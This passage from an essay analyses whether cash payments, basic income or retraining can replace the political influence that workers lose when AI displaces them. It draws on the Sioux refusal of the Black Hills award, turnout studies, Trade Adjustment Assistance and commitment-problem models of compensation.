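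The first premise is therefore plausible but unproved. It rests on intuitions about guardians who do not exist, and thoughtful people's intuitions differ. The practical disagreement is smaller, because Arneson himself supports giving everyone a vote to guard against corrupt elites, and that danger becomes more pressing if a few firms and officials control the AI systems.

### Whether consumption can replace it

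Even if having a say is valuable for its own sake, a large enough payment might leave someone as well off overall as before, though still without a say. Goodin calls this ends-displacing compensation. Whether money can "make up for" lost influence therefore depends partly on whether the phrase means making the person as well off as before or replacing the say itself.

Pettit's account gives a stronger reason to doubt that consumption can make up for lost influence. If the payer can stop the payments, larger payments give the recipient more to lose, which increases the dependence they are supposed to make up for. Someone who gets nine-tenths of her income from a guardian has to be more careful not to annoy the guardian than someone who gets a tenth.

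But this concerns payments that somebody else controls. Anderson thinks people need enough resources of their own to avoid oppression. She argues, for instance, that a parent who stays home with children should be entitled to enough of her partner's income to prevent him from dominating her. Wealth that nobody can easily take away gives its owner some independence, even if it gives her no power over public decisions. The second premise is more convincing when applied to an allowance than to property.

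### The Black Hills

Most of these trades are hypothetical, but the Sioux have faced a real one since 1980. In *United States v. Sioux Nation of Indians*, the Supreme Court voted eight to one to uphold a ruling that the government had taken the Black Hills of South Dakota illegally. According to Teaching American History, the lower court had valued the land at $17.1 million as of 1877 and added $88 million in interest. The Sioux refused the money and said they wanted the land back.

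They still refuse the award, and the fund has grown. Nobody outside the government seems to know exactly how large it is. The Lakota People's Law Project, which campaigns for the land's return, puts it at more than $1 billion. Interested Party (2026), a blog, cites estimates of nearly $2 billion, and Teaching American History says more than $2 billion. When a CNN reporter asked the Interior Department for the balance, the Oglala Sioux Tribe objected. According to ICT, a Native American news outlet, the tribe's president called the request an underhanded way of getting the tribe to accept the award implicitly.

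The tribes are asking for federal land. McGraw Hill's *Oceti Sakowin Fight for Ownership of the Black Hills* (2025) describes a proposed He Sapa Restoration Act, which leaders of several tribes hoped to bring to Congress that year. (Oceti Sakowin is the people's own name, and He Sapa is the Lakota name for the hills.) Interested Party quotes a statement that all nine Sioux tribes in South Dakota have voted to develop legislation to return federal land there.

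The Sioux want, in part, the power to decide what happens in the Black Hills. In May 2026 nine Sioux nations asked a federal court to block exploratory drilling in the Black Hills National Forest, arguing that the government had failed to consider the effects on a sacred site (Owens, 2026, *Sioux Tribes Fight Black Hills Mining Plan Over Sacred Land*). *Protecting the Black Hills and Pe'Sla* (First Nations Development Institute, 2026) reported that by late August opponents had won a temporary restraining order and the company had withdrawn its plan. If the tribes had owned the land, they could have refused the drilling without going to court. In June the Forest Service announced an agreement with the tribes on the stewardship of the Black Elk Wilderness, which Keres (2026), in *Caring for the heart of everything that is*, called a step forward. The agreement brought the tribes closer to having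 a say, but the land is still federal.

The Sioux have refused payment for their lost land for 46 years, which is strong evidence that money does not always replace what people lose. Teaching American History describes them as some of the poorest people in the country, so refusing costs them a great deal. They object to taking payment for the lost land, not to money itself. Fortune (2024) reported that the Cheyenne River Youth Project, a Lakota nonprofit, had bought land beside Bear Butte, a sacred site in western South Dakota.

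Other explanations for the refusal probably all play some part. One is that the price was low. Teaching American History calls the interest compound, but $88 million is 103 years of simple interest at 5% on $17.1 million. Compounding would have brought the total to about $2.6 billion. Some of the anger may therefore be about the amount, although the tribes' public position is that the hills were never for sale.

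If accepting the award would settle the matter, as the Oglala president's reaction suggests he feared, a tribe that hopes to recover land also has a practical reason to refuse the money. Unlike the Sioux, a person whose occupation has disappeared usually has nothing definite to hold out for.

It also matters who is refusing the money, because tribal governments speak for their nations but not all of their members agree. A South Dakota attorney once met with individuals who wanted a share of the payout, over the objections of the Rosebud Sioux president. Both positions could be sincere. A member with unpaid bills might think the hills irreplaceable and still want her share, since refusing it would not bring them back.

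The Black Hills case is also about sacred land. A say over a company's hiring or a city's budget is a different kind of thing, and few people have a comparable history with either. The case shows that a whole people will turn down a very large sum for decades for some losses, but it doesn't show that lost influence at work or in politics is usually that kind of loss.

### People who would sell their say

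Some people would gladly accept money in exchange for influence. A worker who never cared for union meetings might give up her vote in them for an extra week's pay, and it seems condescending to tell her that she has lost something priceless. Rawls gives her some support, since he thought people could decide for themselves how much of their lives to give to politics.

One difficulty is that people may sell their influence for far less than they stand to lose together. Suppose a buyer in a country of a million voters offers $20 for each vote, and being governed by the buyer would cost every citizen $1,000. A voter with a 1 in 100,000 chance of casting the deciding vote expects the sale to cost her one cent, so she takes the $20. If just over half the voters reason this way, the buyer pays about $10 million for control of the country, and the citizens lose about $1 billion between them. Each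 seller ends up $980 worse off, and each citizen who refused to sell ends up $1,000 worse off. The sellers were not foolish, but each considered only the effect of selling her own vote, not the combined effect of all the sales.

Anderson also makes an argument that does not depend on the arithmetic. She thinks people cannot irrevocably sign away their basic freedoms, because the other citizens who would have to honor the contract owe each person the conditions of equal standing, and her permission doesn't release them from that duty. Similarly, she says, we may not abandon someone dying by the side of the road just because he gave us permission earlier. Critics will still find this paternalistic. Anderson replies that the rule lets people choose not to use the freedoms it guarantees, so a citizen may ignore politics all her life but can't give up the right to take part later.

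The hardest case is a sale that everyone wants. Suppose all the members of the first island agree to hand power to the guardian in return for doubling their consumption. If they can take the power back by a later vote, they have only delegated it. If they cannot, they have also sold it on behalf of their children, who will grow up under a guardian they did not choose and may not think the extra consumption was worth it.

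## Do cash and retraining bring back civic participation?

According to one theory in political science, a displaced worker who receives a decent payment becomes more likely to vote, join a party or campaign, and so regains part of her explicit influence. If this is right, nobody would need to choose between money and influence. Researchers have tested the theory using randomized cash trials, casino dividends, lottery wins and records of mass layoffs.

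### The resource model

Sidney Verba, Kay Lehman Schlozman and Henry Brady set out the resource model of participation in *Voice and Equality* (1995). In this model, people with more money, time and skills take part in politics more because it is easier for them. Even a voter has to register, get to the polling place, perhaps wait in line, and learn something about the candidates, and a volunteer or a candidate has to do far more. The skills are ordinary ones, such as chairing a meeting or writing a clear letter, and many people learn them at work.

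Income gets special attention because richer people vote more than poorer people in most Western democracies. Akee, Copeland and colleagues (2018), in *Family Income and the Intergenerational Transmission of Voting Behavior*, point out that this is odd, since a well-paid lawyer gives up more income than a cashier by spending an hour in line. The usual explanations are that income pays for schooling and health, which make politics easier to follow, and that it puts people in neighborhoods and social circles where others vote. Either explanation implies diminishing returns, so an extra $1,000 should affect voting a good deal in a poor household and hardly at all in a rich one.

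Displacement changes all of these resources at once. A laid-off worker has less money but more time, and over the years she may lose the skills and contacts that came with the job, so the model makes no clear prediction about how displacement affects participation. It does predict that cash will make poor recipients more active, since a payment replaces the money and lets them keep the time. Retraining teaches new job skills, but not necessarily civic skills such as chairing a meeting.

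### Cash for adults

The cleanest test of that prediction is an American trial in which nonprofit organizations gave 1,000 low-income adults $1,000 a month for three years and gave 2,000 others $50 a month. The researchers assigned people to the two groups at random, so any later difference in their politics should come from the money. Broockman, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *The Causal Effects of Income on Political Attitudes and Behavior*, found no effect on political participation or engagement. The team took voter registration and turnout from official records rather than from participants' own reports, according to *Key Findings*, a summary by OpenResearch, the lab behind the trial.

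Richer Americans vote more often than poorer ones. Broockman and colleagues found no detectable effect of cash on voting, and their estimates are precise enough to rule out an effect as large as that gap would predict from the extra income, though not a smaller one. At least part of the gap must therefore come from things that tend to go with income, such as schooling or upbringing, which cash alone does not supply.

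Three years of unconditional cash also barely changed recipients' party loyalty, trust in institutions or support for democracy. Surprisingly, there was some evidence that recipients came to see work as more important and to support work requirements in government programs.

Interviews with the participants help explain why so little changed. People who avoided politics told OpenResearch that they found it divisive, had lost faith in it, had no attention to spare, or did not know enough and had no time or friends to help them learn. A monthly payment might free some time and attention, but it does not make politics less unpleasant. One recipient who became politically active credited a friend from volunteer work at a health clinic for inviting them to political events.

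Recipients did come to approve more of their state's governor, though approval alone gives them no more influence over what the governor does. The effect was larger in Illinois, and in states with Democratic governors generally, than in Texas and states with Republican ones. The governors had no role in the payments, so the researchers suspect that people in a better mood judged incumbents more favorably. Rendleman and Yoder, in *Do Government Benefits Affect Officeholders' Electoral Fortunes?*, found that when states introduced a tax credit for low earners, the governors responsible also gained approval and votes, though the gains faded after the first years.

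Halfway through a long-running study of children in rural North Carolina, a casino opened on the Eastern Cherokee reservation, and the tribe began sharing part of the profits with all its adult members, regardless of income. Akee and colleagues used non-Indian families in the same area, who received nothing, as a comparison group. They matched parents and children to voter files and found that payments averaging about $4,700 a year had no effect on the parents' turnout, whether the family had started out rich or poor. They suspect that most people's voting habits are set by middle age.

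The children, who were 13 to 17 when the payments began, responded differently. The money raised adult turnout among those from poorer homes by 8 to 20 percentage points, depending on their age and how the researchers measured voting. It had no effect on turnout among those from better-off homes, which fits the prediction of diminishing returns. Akee, Copeland and colleagues stress in the journal version of the study, *Human Capital and Voting Behavior across Generations* (2020), that the parents' result contradicts the standard models of voting.

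If a similar pattern held for displaced workers, a payment to a 45-year-old who has lost her job would do little for her own participation, and might considerably increase her teenage son's some years later. But Akee and colleagues suggest that the children may have voted more because more of them finished high school on time and gained social skills. If so, the benefit depends on school continuing to draw young people into civic life, which is less certain in a country with few jobs for them afterward.

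Evidence from Europe is more mixed. Geys and Sørensen, in *The causal effect of affluence on voter turnout*, used the random timing and size of lottery wins in Norway to estimate that a win in the years just before an election raises a person's turnout by 1.6 to 1.9 points. A later paper on Brazil, in its review of the research, lists the same study among those that found no effect, so the finding is not firm. Schafer and colleagues (2021), in *Making Unequal Democracy Work*, matched tax records with voter rolls in a large city in northern Italy and found that turnout fell by 3 points when a household stopped earning any taxable income. Cash might prevent that drop, but a household usually stops earning because someone has lost a job, and tax records cannot easily separate the effect of losing the income from the effect of losing the work.

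### Who pays, and on what terms

Private donors paid for the American trial. Most proposals for displaced workers have the government paying, and there the results look different.

In January 2017 Finland's government replaced the unemployment benefits of 2,000 randomly chosen people with an unconditional €560 a month for two years. This was about the same as the benefit it replaced, so people who stayed unemployed had about the same income as before. Recipients could stop looking for work without penalty, and if they found a job they kept the money on top of their pay.

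Hirvonen, Schafer and Tukiainen (2024), in *Policy feedback and voter turnout*, found electronic voting records for 655 of the recipients and about 54,000 people who stayed on ordinary benefits. In the municipal elections of April 2017, about four months after the first payment, 36% of the comparison group voted, and turnout among recipients was about 3 points higher. With so few recipients, the margin of error is also about 3 points, so the true average effect could be anywhere from roughly zero to 6 points. The rise came from occasional voters, the middle half of the sample, whose turnout rose by 6.5 points. There was no clear change among people who hardly ever vote or nearly always do. Two years later, after the payments had ended, occasional voters who had received them were still about 5 points more likely to vote than those who had not. By 2021 the estimate had shrunk to about 3 points,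 too small to distinguish from chance.

Turnout rose by about 5 points among recipients who spent most of 2017 unemployed, but not among those who spent most of it in a job. Under the resource model, the effect should have been strongest among recipients who found work, since only they had more money than before. The groups are small, and the difference between them could be due to chance. However, a separate survey is consistent with this result. Recipients trusted parliament and other people more than the comparison group did, and were more likely to feel that they could influence social issues, though only 28% of recipients and 20% of the comparison group responded.

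Hirvonen and colleagues think the lack of conditions explains most of the effect. They draw on earlier research by the political scientist Joe Soss, who argued that clients of closely supervised welfare programs learn to see themselves as subordinates of the government. Someone on ordinary Finnish benefits who missed the goals in her employment plan risked losing her benefit. A basic income recipient might get the same warning letter, since the employment office did not know who was in the experiment, but her basic income could not be cut. If Hirvonen and colleagues are right, how secure a payment is affects whether people take part in politics, even when its size stays the same. That matters for retraining programs, which usually pay people only while they attend.

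Alaska has paid its residents a dividend from its oil fund since 1982. *Does a universal basic income affect voter turnout?* (Loeffler, 2022) found that turnout rose after the state introduced the dividend. *Unconditional cash transfers & voter turnout* (James, Rivera and Smith, 2025) used yearly changes in the size of the check, which arrives a month before election day, to estimate its effect. It found that a 10% larger check, or about $190 more, raised turnout in elections for governor by 1.4 percentage points, mostly among the young and the poor.

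That is a very large effect for $190. Each recipient in the OpenResearch trial got $36,000 over three years and voted no more than before. If Alaskans vote because of what the money buys them, that trial should have found an even larger effect. It probably matters more that the state pays everyone at once, just before an election. James and colleagues use survey data to argue that larger checks make voters less apathetic. Alaskans may also be voting partly to influence the size of the check, which their politicians have fought over for years.

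Araújo estimated that a basic income in the Brazilian city of Maricá raised voter turnout by 3 percentage points. The program paid each recipient about $35 a month in money they could spend only locally. Hirvonen and colleagues warn that studies of this kind compare whole cities or states, where many other things can change in the same years.

Public payments seem to raise turnout by a few percentage points, while private payments have not. However, no experiment has given people the same money from a government and from a charity to test whether the source explains the difference.

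### Time without a job

Displaced workers also gain time, and in Brazil some used it to enter politics. In *Job Loss and Political Entry*, Barros and Schmeißer (2025) linked the employment records of all formal workers to lists of party members and local candidates. They compared people who lost their jobs in mass layoffs with workers at other firms who were similar in characteristics such as age, education, wage and years in the job. Laid-off workers were 12% more likely to join a party. They were also 6% more likely to run for local office in the first election cycle after the layoff, and up to 28% more likely in the next two.

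These increases start from low rates. If 10 in every 1,000 comparable workers would have run for office anyway, a 28% rise means about three more candidates. But the effect appeared among men and women, in richer and poorer places, and in parties of the left, center and right. Laid-off workers also became more likely to donate to candidates and to work on campaigns.

Some of this participation was a search for work. Candidacies rose most among people who could expect to lose the most income and in towns that paid councilors better, and winning parties in Brazil often reward their members with government jobs. People who become councilors for the salary still gain influence, since they vote on the town's budget. The fixed number of council seats may be a more serious problem. A few laid-off workers can take this route, but if AI displaced half a town's workers, most of them would be competing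 with one another for the same seats.

Barros and Schmeißer also tested the effect of unemployment benefits. Brazilian workers can make a new claim only if at least 16 months have passed since their last layoff, so workers who fall just short of the limit are a good comparison for those who just pass it. Eligibility made people less likely to work and more likely to join a party or run for office, probably because the benefits gave them time. The effect was larger among the better educated, whose party memberships rose by 6.2% and candidacies by 13% over the next two election cycles.

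*Does Employment Shift Mothers' Voting Behavior and Political Identity?* (Bastian, 2026) reports a related result. Americans with jobs vote more than those without, but employment lowered turnout among lower-income mothers who were pushed into work by changes in tax credits and welfare rules over five decades. It also made them less likely to register, less informed about politics and more conservative. The effects were largest for unmarried, younger and less educated mothers, who presumably had the least time to spare.

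The study's method depends on the assumption that the policies affected mothers' politics only by getting them to work. The welfare reform of the 1990s also put more conditions on aid, and if Soss is right about supervision, those conditions could have kept some mothers from voting whether or not they found jobs. This is less of a problem for the tax credit, which pays people for working without supervising them. Even if Bastian's estimate is correct, it covers mothers in low-paid jobs and is weak evidence about a designer who loses well-paid work she could do on her own schedule.

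### What the workplace supplied

Work draws people into politics in ways that are hard to replace with free time. Colleagues discuss it, and unions register voters, recruit candidates and pay for campaigns. Barros and Schmeißer cite studies in which voter turnout rises with local unemployment and others in which it falls among people who lose their jobs. Both can be true if layoffs anger a town while the people laid off withdraw from politics.

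The evidence on unions is more consistent. In the United States it comes largely from right-to-work laws, which forbid contracts that require every worker a union represents to help pay for it. *From the Bargaining Table to the Ballot Box* (2018), by James Feigenbaum, Alexander Hertel-Fernandez and Vanessa Williamson, compared neighboring counties on either side of state borders between 1980 and 2016. After a state passed such a law, turnout in its counties was 2 to 3 points lower than across the border. Democratic candidates also lost votes, unions gave less money to campaigns, and fewer working-class people served in legislatures.

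A fall of 2 or 3 points is about as large as the rise in Finland, but it covers everyone in the county, including people who never belonged to a union. Unions therefore reach people that payments to individuals do not. *Right to Work or Right to Vote?* (2025) looks beyond turnout to the rules of elections. It finds that right-to-work laws substantially weakened electoral democracy in the states that passed them, even after accounting for Republican control of the government, but cautions that it is hard to show what caused the decline.

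AI would weaken unions differently, because members who lose their jobs stop paying dues. The effect on campaigns could still be similar, since a union with half the members has about half the money and volunteers. Displaced members could in principle pay their dues from a UBI, but unions mostly recruit at workplaces, and people without an employer get little from a union whose main business is bargaining with one.

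### What retraining has achieved

Retraining seems more likely than cash to return people to a workplace, since it aims to get them a new job. The longest American experience with it is Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), a federal program Congress created in 1962 and broadened in 1974 for people who lose their jobs to foreign competition. A group of at least three workers, their union, their employer or a state official petitions the Department of Labor, and an investigator decides whether imports or a move of production abroad contributed importantly to the layoffs. If so, the workers can get paid training, income support after their unemployment insurance runs out (generally on condition that they train), and help with job searches and moving costs. The program's authorization lapsed in July 2022, and the department stopped certifying new groups.

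A 2012 evaluation led by Mathematica Policy Research for the department had discouraging results. It compared TAA participants with similar people who had claimed unemployment insurance. Participants worked less while they were training, and in the fourth year they still earned less than the comparison group, though about as many had jobs.

The economist Benjamin Hyman was more positive in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2018). Some TAA investigators approve petitions more readily than others, and workers cannot choose who handles their group's case, so Hyman could compare similar workers whose cases went to lenient or strict investigators. This avoids the problem that people who sign up for training may differ from those who do not. Approved workers earned about $50,000 more over the following ten years, partly because more of them were working. But the yearly gain shrank and disappeared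 by the end of the decade. Hyman attributes the lasting part of the benefit more to training than to income support.

Ten years of higher earnings is an achievement, and Hyman's study has the stronger design of the two. But the gains later faded, which is a bad sign for workers displaced by AI, because the skills TAA taught lost their advantage even without machines that could also learn the new occupation.

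Many workers who lost jobs to trade never received cash or retraining from Trade Adjustment Assistance. *How responsive is Trade Adjustment Assistance?* (Kim and Pelc, 2020) used 20 years of petitions to measure how closely the program followed job losses from trade. It found the program 1.7 to 3.3 times more responsive than earlier estimates had suggested, but much less responsive than it had been in the 1990s. Earlier research had found that workers relied on disability insurance and early retirement instead. People on either may have enough to live on, but they no longer do work that others depend on.

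A version of TAA for AI would also miss the young people whom firms never hired, because they have no former employer to name in a petition and no layoff for an investigator to trace to a cause.

None of these evaluations measured whether the new job came with a union or any other means of acting together. In 2024 only about 6% of private-sector employees in the United States belonged to a union, so a retrained worker who took a typical private job would be unlikely to join one. Hyman also found that TAA made workers in the hardest-hit regions more likely to change industries and move away. This is good for their earnings, but a machinist who leaves a factory town for a job in another state also leaves the union branch, the neighbors and the local politicians who knew her.

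### Voting more and counting less

Most of these studies measure turnout, because it is easy to get from official records. Participation is what people do, such as voting, donating or running for office, and influence is the difference it makes. Influence can fall while participation stays the same, because a government can respond less to the same number of votes.

Getting more poor people to vote should move policy somewhat in their favor, judging by research that Akee and colleagues cite. In some of that research, politicians voted in line with their constituents' preferences about three-quarters of the time. Other work suggests that policy favors the kinds of people who vote.

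In the Finnish areas Hirvonen and colleagues studied, about 63% of employed people voted, against 36% of the unemployed. If the unemployed are a tenth of eligible voters, they cast 6.0% of the votes. The extra 3 points of turnout from the basic income would raise that to 6.4%, while equal turnout would raise it to 10%. These figures suggest that the basic income closes about a tenth of the gap, which is worthwhile but well short of an equal say.

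Suppose turnout among displaced people rises by the same 3 points, from 36% to 39%, but officials come to need citizens' taxes and labor less and respond half as much to each vote. Very roughly, the group's influence falls to 54% of what it was (39/36 × 0.5 ≈ 0.54). Researchers who looked only at voting records would report a success. Nobody knows how far responsiveness would fall, or whether it would fall at all, but a few more points of turnout could not make up for a large drop.

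Something milder may already happen after American layoffs. Federal law requires large employers to announce mass layoffs in advance, and *From Pink Slips to Polling Stations* (Hernandez Martinez, Krolikowski and McCallum, 2026) compared counties where firms made such announcements with similar counties in the same state. The announcements changed who turned out, which moved the vote toward Democrats in races for several offices. But they did not clearly change who won, and they led to no detectable policy changes in the transfer payments people received. One explanation is that the vote in most counties is not close enough for a small swing to change the winner, which would be true even if the government were very responsive.

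### What the studies could not test

The people in these studies differ from those whom AI may displace. According to its research plan, *The causal effects of sustained unconditional cash transfers*, the OpenResearch trial was open only to people aged 21 to 40 with household incomes up to three times the federal poverty level who received neither disability benefits nor a housing subsidy. A 52-year-old translator who used to earn a good salary could not have taken part. Participants also knew the money would stop after three years. Someone who expects a payment for life might spend her time differently, for example by taking on a volunteer post that needs years of commitment.

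Finland's payments came from the state, but they lasted two years and went only to the unemployed. Alaska's dividend is public, lasting and universal, but at around $1,900 a year it is far too little to live on. No study has covered a payment that had all three features and was large enough to replace a wage.

Even a larger or longer trial could not measure a loss of implicit influence. A trial compares people who get money with people who don't, but both groups live under the same government, which still depends on millions of other people's work and taxes. If AI ended that dependence, officials could become less responsive to both groups by the same amount, and the comparison would not change. Detecting this loss would require comparing whole countries, including some whose governments already need little from their citizens.

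## Will payments last once recipients have lost their bargaining power?

A payment meant to replace a lifetime of wages would have to last decades longer than any of the cash trials, under future governments. Workers who can still strike, or whose union still supplies campaign volunteers, are well placed to win such a payment, but they may have little power to keep it once AI does their jobs.

Social scientists call this a commitment problem, meaning that a promise is not credible because the promiser will later have no reason to keep it. Even if one legislature sincerely votes for generous payments, another can cut them fifteen years later, when it has other uses for the money and little to fear from the recipients.

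### Why a group might turn down cash

Governments often help farmers by propping up crop prices. Most economists consider this wasteful, because it keeps people in farming who would produce more elsewhere. A check for the same amount would leave the farmers just as well off and cost everyone else less. Yet farmers have often campaigned for price supports. *Inefficient Redistribution* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2001) explains this with two assumptions: a government cannot bind its successors, and a group's political power grows with its size, at least up to a point.

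Their model has two periods and two kinds of worker. Manufacturers produce more than farmers, so every young person ought to go into manufacturing. In the first period the farmers have enough power to tax the manufacturers. They can keep the money for people who already farm, or take it as a price subsidy, which goes to anyone who farms and so draws in newcomers. But the tax in the second period depends on how many farmers there are by then. If all the young people have gone into manufacturing, the farmers may be too few to get anything. They may therefore choose the subsidy, even though they have to share it, to keep up their numbers.

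Everyone would do better if the young took factory jobs and the farmers went on receiving the same money. But once the young had gone, nobody would have a reason to keep paying the farmers.

The model produces this result only for groups whose future power is uncertain. A group large enough to stay powerful regardless takes cash, and a group with no power gets nothing. Acemoglu and Robinson think this helps explain why declining industries tend to get the most wasteful kinds of help.

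Some history fits the idea that groups defend their numbers to keep their influence. When the French government tried to lower farm prices in the early 1960s, the large farmers who ran the national federation opposed it. According to one historian, price supports suited them partly because they kept small farmers on the land, where their votes added to the federation's influence. Research cited by Acemoglu and Robinson found that unions accept some job losses, but strike when the cuts would remove so many members or shop-floor representatives that the union might collapse. This evidence is not conclusive, because a group may also be large as a result of the help it has won.

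A translators' association could face the same choice over AI. It could ask for payments to its current members, or for a rule that a human translator must approve every court document. The payments might be worth more to each current member, but the rule would give a 22-year-old a reason to train as a translator, so the association would still have members in 2045.

### What happens after a group accepts

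The political scientist Jason Davis applied the idea to trade in *Protection as a Commitment Problem* (2019). In his model, an industry threatened by imports lobbies for either a tariff or a payment. In any single year it would do better with the payment, which costs the economy less and no other industry bothers to oppose. But if it takes the payment and lets the imports in, it shrinks, and from then on it has to spend more to get the same influence.

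The workers could in principle use some of the money to keep lobbying, but Davis gives two reasons why they probably couldn't do it for long. First, they would scatter into other industries, where they would be hard to organize and too few to make their new industry's lobby fight for their old payment. Second, a government can keep paying some former workers and drop the rest, whereas a tariff protects everyone in the industry. Those still out of work may not fight hard for people who have found jobs.

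Workers displaced by AI would be scattered at least as badly, since many might have no new industry to join. But a UBI would be harder to divide than a payment to former steelworkers, because a government that wanted to drop some recipients would have to introduce a test of who qualifies, which people would notice.

According to Davis, an industry is more likely to accept compensation instead of a tariff when the government can raise and distribute money efficiently, when a tariff would do a lot of economic damage because buyers respond strongly to prices, when powerful customers lobby against the tariff, and when the industry expects to keep most of its influence afterward. An industry that is weak to begin with gets neither a tariff nor a payment.

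With AI, some of these conditions favor compensation and others favor limits. The United States can distribute money, and rich companies lobby against limits on AI, so compensation is easier to win. But a group that expects AI to replace nearly all its members also expects to lose nearly all its influence, so it has a strong reason to hold out for limits. Graduates whom firms never hired resemble the industry that gets nothing.

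Davis's best illustration is footwear. Imports supply 98% of the shoes Americans buy, and the domestic industry employs only about 12,000 people, yet shoe tariffs are among the highest in the country. New Balance makes about three-quarters of its shoes abroad, so it pays the tariff on most of what it sells, but it lobbied hard to keep the tariff. Davis argues that it did so because cutting the tariff would have closed its factories in Maine and ended its influence over the state's senators. In November 2016 those senators announced a provision in a defense bill requiring the military to buy 125,000 pairs of New Balance shoes a year.

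The steel case is less convincing. Steel companies fought for quotas while they expected imports to ruin them. By the early 1990s a cheaper production method, the minimill, had made the industry's survival more likely. In 1992 the companies stopped seeking to extend a deal that limited foreign exports, and steel became one of the main users of Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA). Davis takes this as a shift from protection to compensation. But the shift was not permanent, because in 2025 President Trump put a 50% tariff on most imported steel.

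The model also implies that compensation will usually be temporary, and the record supports this prediction. Workers could claim TAA benefits for only about two years.

### A worked example

Even a small risk of later cuts can make a good offer not worth accepting, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a port's union contract limits automation, and this protection is worth $60,000 a year to each dockworker. The government offers each of them $80,000 a year instead if the union gives up the limits. In any year after the first, however, a new government could permanently cut the payment to $20,000.

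If a dockworker values a dollar next year at 95 cents today (a discount factor of 0.95), a sum paid every year forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.95), or 20 times the yearly amount. Protection is worth 1,200 and a promise that the government always keeps is worth 1,600, so the offer looks generous.

Now let p be the chance each year that the government makes the cut. The payment has two parts. The 20 always arrives and is worth 20/0.05 = 400. The other 60 arrives only while the promise holds, and the chance that it still holds after t years is (1 − p) multiplied by itself t times. Adding up the discounted years gives:

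value of the promise = 20/0.05 + 60/(1 − 0.95(1 − p))

If p, the yearly chance that the payments are cut, is 5%, the promise is worth about 1,015, which is less than protection. The promise and protection are worth the same when p is about 2.6%. At that rate the promise would last 38 years on average and have a 77% chance of surviving the first ten decisions about whether to cut it. Most people would trust a government that reliable, but the dockworkers would still gain nothing by accepting the promise instead of protection.

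Some dockworkers should accept a much riskier promise. For someone who has ten years left to work and doesn't care what happens after that, the break-even risk is about 10.5% a year. Older members could reasonably vote to sell the limits while younger ones vote to keep them.

The government could also remove the risk by paying the full amount up front. A lump sum of $1.2 million per worker would match the value of protection, and nobody could cut it afterward. For 3,000 dockworkers that would cost $3.6 billion, which a government might manage, but it could not do the same for half the workforce.

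### When protection is not safe either

With AI, protection isn't certain to last, although the example has so far assumed it is. Ships can go to an automated port in another country. A publisher bound by a contract to use human illustrators can lose its readers to one that isn't. If protection has its own yearly chance of becoming worthless, its value falls, and the dockworkers can accept a higher risk that the payment will stop.

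| Yearly risk that protection collapses | Value of protection | Break-even risk if the government cuts the payment to 20 | Break-even risk if it cuts the payment to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,200 | 2.6% | 1.8% |
| 2% | 870 | 8.2% | 4.4% |
| 5% | 615 | 24% | 8.4% |
| 10% | 414 | Payment always better | 15% |

If protection has a 10% chance of collapsing each year, the dockworkers should take the payment even if they know the government will cut it to 20 the following year. This is the strongest argument for compensation in trades where AI is improving quickly, because a group that refuses money to keep its power can end up with neither.

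The last column shows the effect of removing the guaranteed 20. If the government can cut the payment to nothing, the break-even risk at a 5% chance of collapse falls from 24% to 8.4%. A small guaranteed payment may therefore matter more than a large one that can be taken away.

Assuming a constant yearly risk is also a simplification. The risk of a cut would probably be low while the dockworkers were still organized and rise as their union weakened, so the promise would look safest when they had to decide.

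### The vote as a commitment

If promises of money are hard to believe, one solution is to give recipients the power to set the payment themselves. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, use this idea to explain why European elites, who stood to pay higher taxes, gave poorer men the vote.

In their model, a rich elite governs, and the poor majority can threaten a revolution only occasionally, such as during a slump or after a lost war. While the threat lasts, the elite can offer transfers to prevent a revolution, but everyone knows the transfers will stop when the threat passes. If threats are rare, the poor expect so little from the promised transfers that they would rather revolt, so the elite extends the vote instead. The poor majority can then set taxes even in quiet years.

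If threats are frequent, the elite can pay the poor without giving up power, because the poor know that it will soon have to pay again. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why Germany, which had Europe's largest socialist party, built a welfare state in the nineteenth century without full democracy, while Britain and France extended the vote. In Britain, taxes rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to about 19% in 1927, although the First World War must account for part of the increase.

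Historians and economists dispute the account. The paper quotes Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced the 1832 reform, as wanting "to prevent the necessity of revolution". Osborne's *Comment on a passage in "Why did the West extend the franchise?"* (2024) argues that the paper misinterprets Grey. Lizzeri and Persico, in *Why did the elites extend the suffrage*, accept that the threat of violence helped bring about reform in Britain but question whether it was serious enough to persuade the elite by itself. Acemoglu and Robinson have also corrected the paper's central proposition, and *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020) comments on that correction. The basic point, that giving people power can be more credible than making them a promise, does not depend on what Grey meant.

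On the most hopeful reading, citizens of democracies can use the votes they already have to get a UBI and keep it. But the model assumes that nobody can take voting rights back, and that the majority's preferred tax becomes law unaffected by lobbying. Both assumptions are less plausible in a country whose officials no longer need citizens' work and taxes. People would also have fewer ways to frighten a government into new concessions. People in countries without real elections would be worse off, because their governments would have less reason to pay them or give them a vote.

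### What the public would choose

The theory concerns what threatened groups want, but the wider public may want something else. Di Tella and Rodrik (2020), in *Labour Market Shocks and the Demand for Trade Protection*, showed 5,685 Americans an invented news story about a garment plant. In the control version, the plant announced its plans for the year. In the other versions, the plant was about to close, with 900 jobs at risk, and the story gave one of six causes. Respondents then chose whether the federal government should do nothing, give financial help to workers who lose their jobs, or restrict garment imports.

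In the control group, about 70% chose financial help and 9% chose import limits. Among people who read about the closure, support for import limits rose to 20%, while support for financial help stayed at about 69%. Nearly all the new supporters of import limits would otherwise have wanted the government to do nothing.

The share who wanted import limits was 29% when the plant was moving production to Cambodia, 23% when it was moving production to France, and 14% when the cause was automation.

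A clear majority therefore preferred money to protection, which is a bad sign for a group hoping for public support in refusing compensation. But the respondents were not at risk, and the question offered no option to limit the machines. Restricting imports does little for workers replaced by new technology, so the low figure for automation doesn't show how many people would have supported a rule on staffing. Respondents also couldn't take into account whether the financial help would last.

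### Would UBI recipients be like pensioners?

Pensions are the best evidence against the theory. Retired people cannot strike, yet pensions have lasted for generations. *The Electoral Effects of Old-Age Assistance*, a post on the political science blog Broadstreet, describes the common view that social programs are easier to create than to cut because they turn recipients into voters who defend them.

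The best-known case is Social Security, the US public pension. Political activity usually rises with income, but Campbell (2002), in *Self-Interest, Social Security, and the Distinctive Participation Patterns of Senior Citizens*, found that poorer retirees are more active than richer ones in defending Social Security, in part because they depend on it more. The difference is largest for writing letters about the program, but it also appears in voting and donations.

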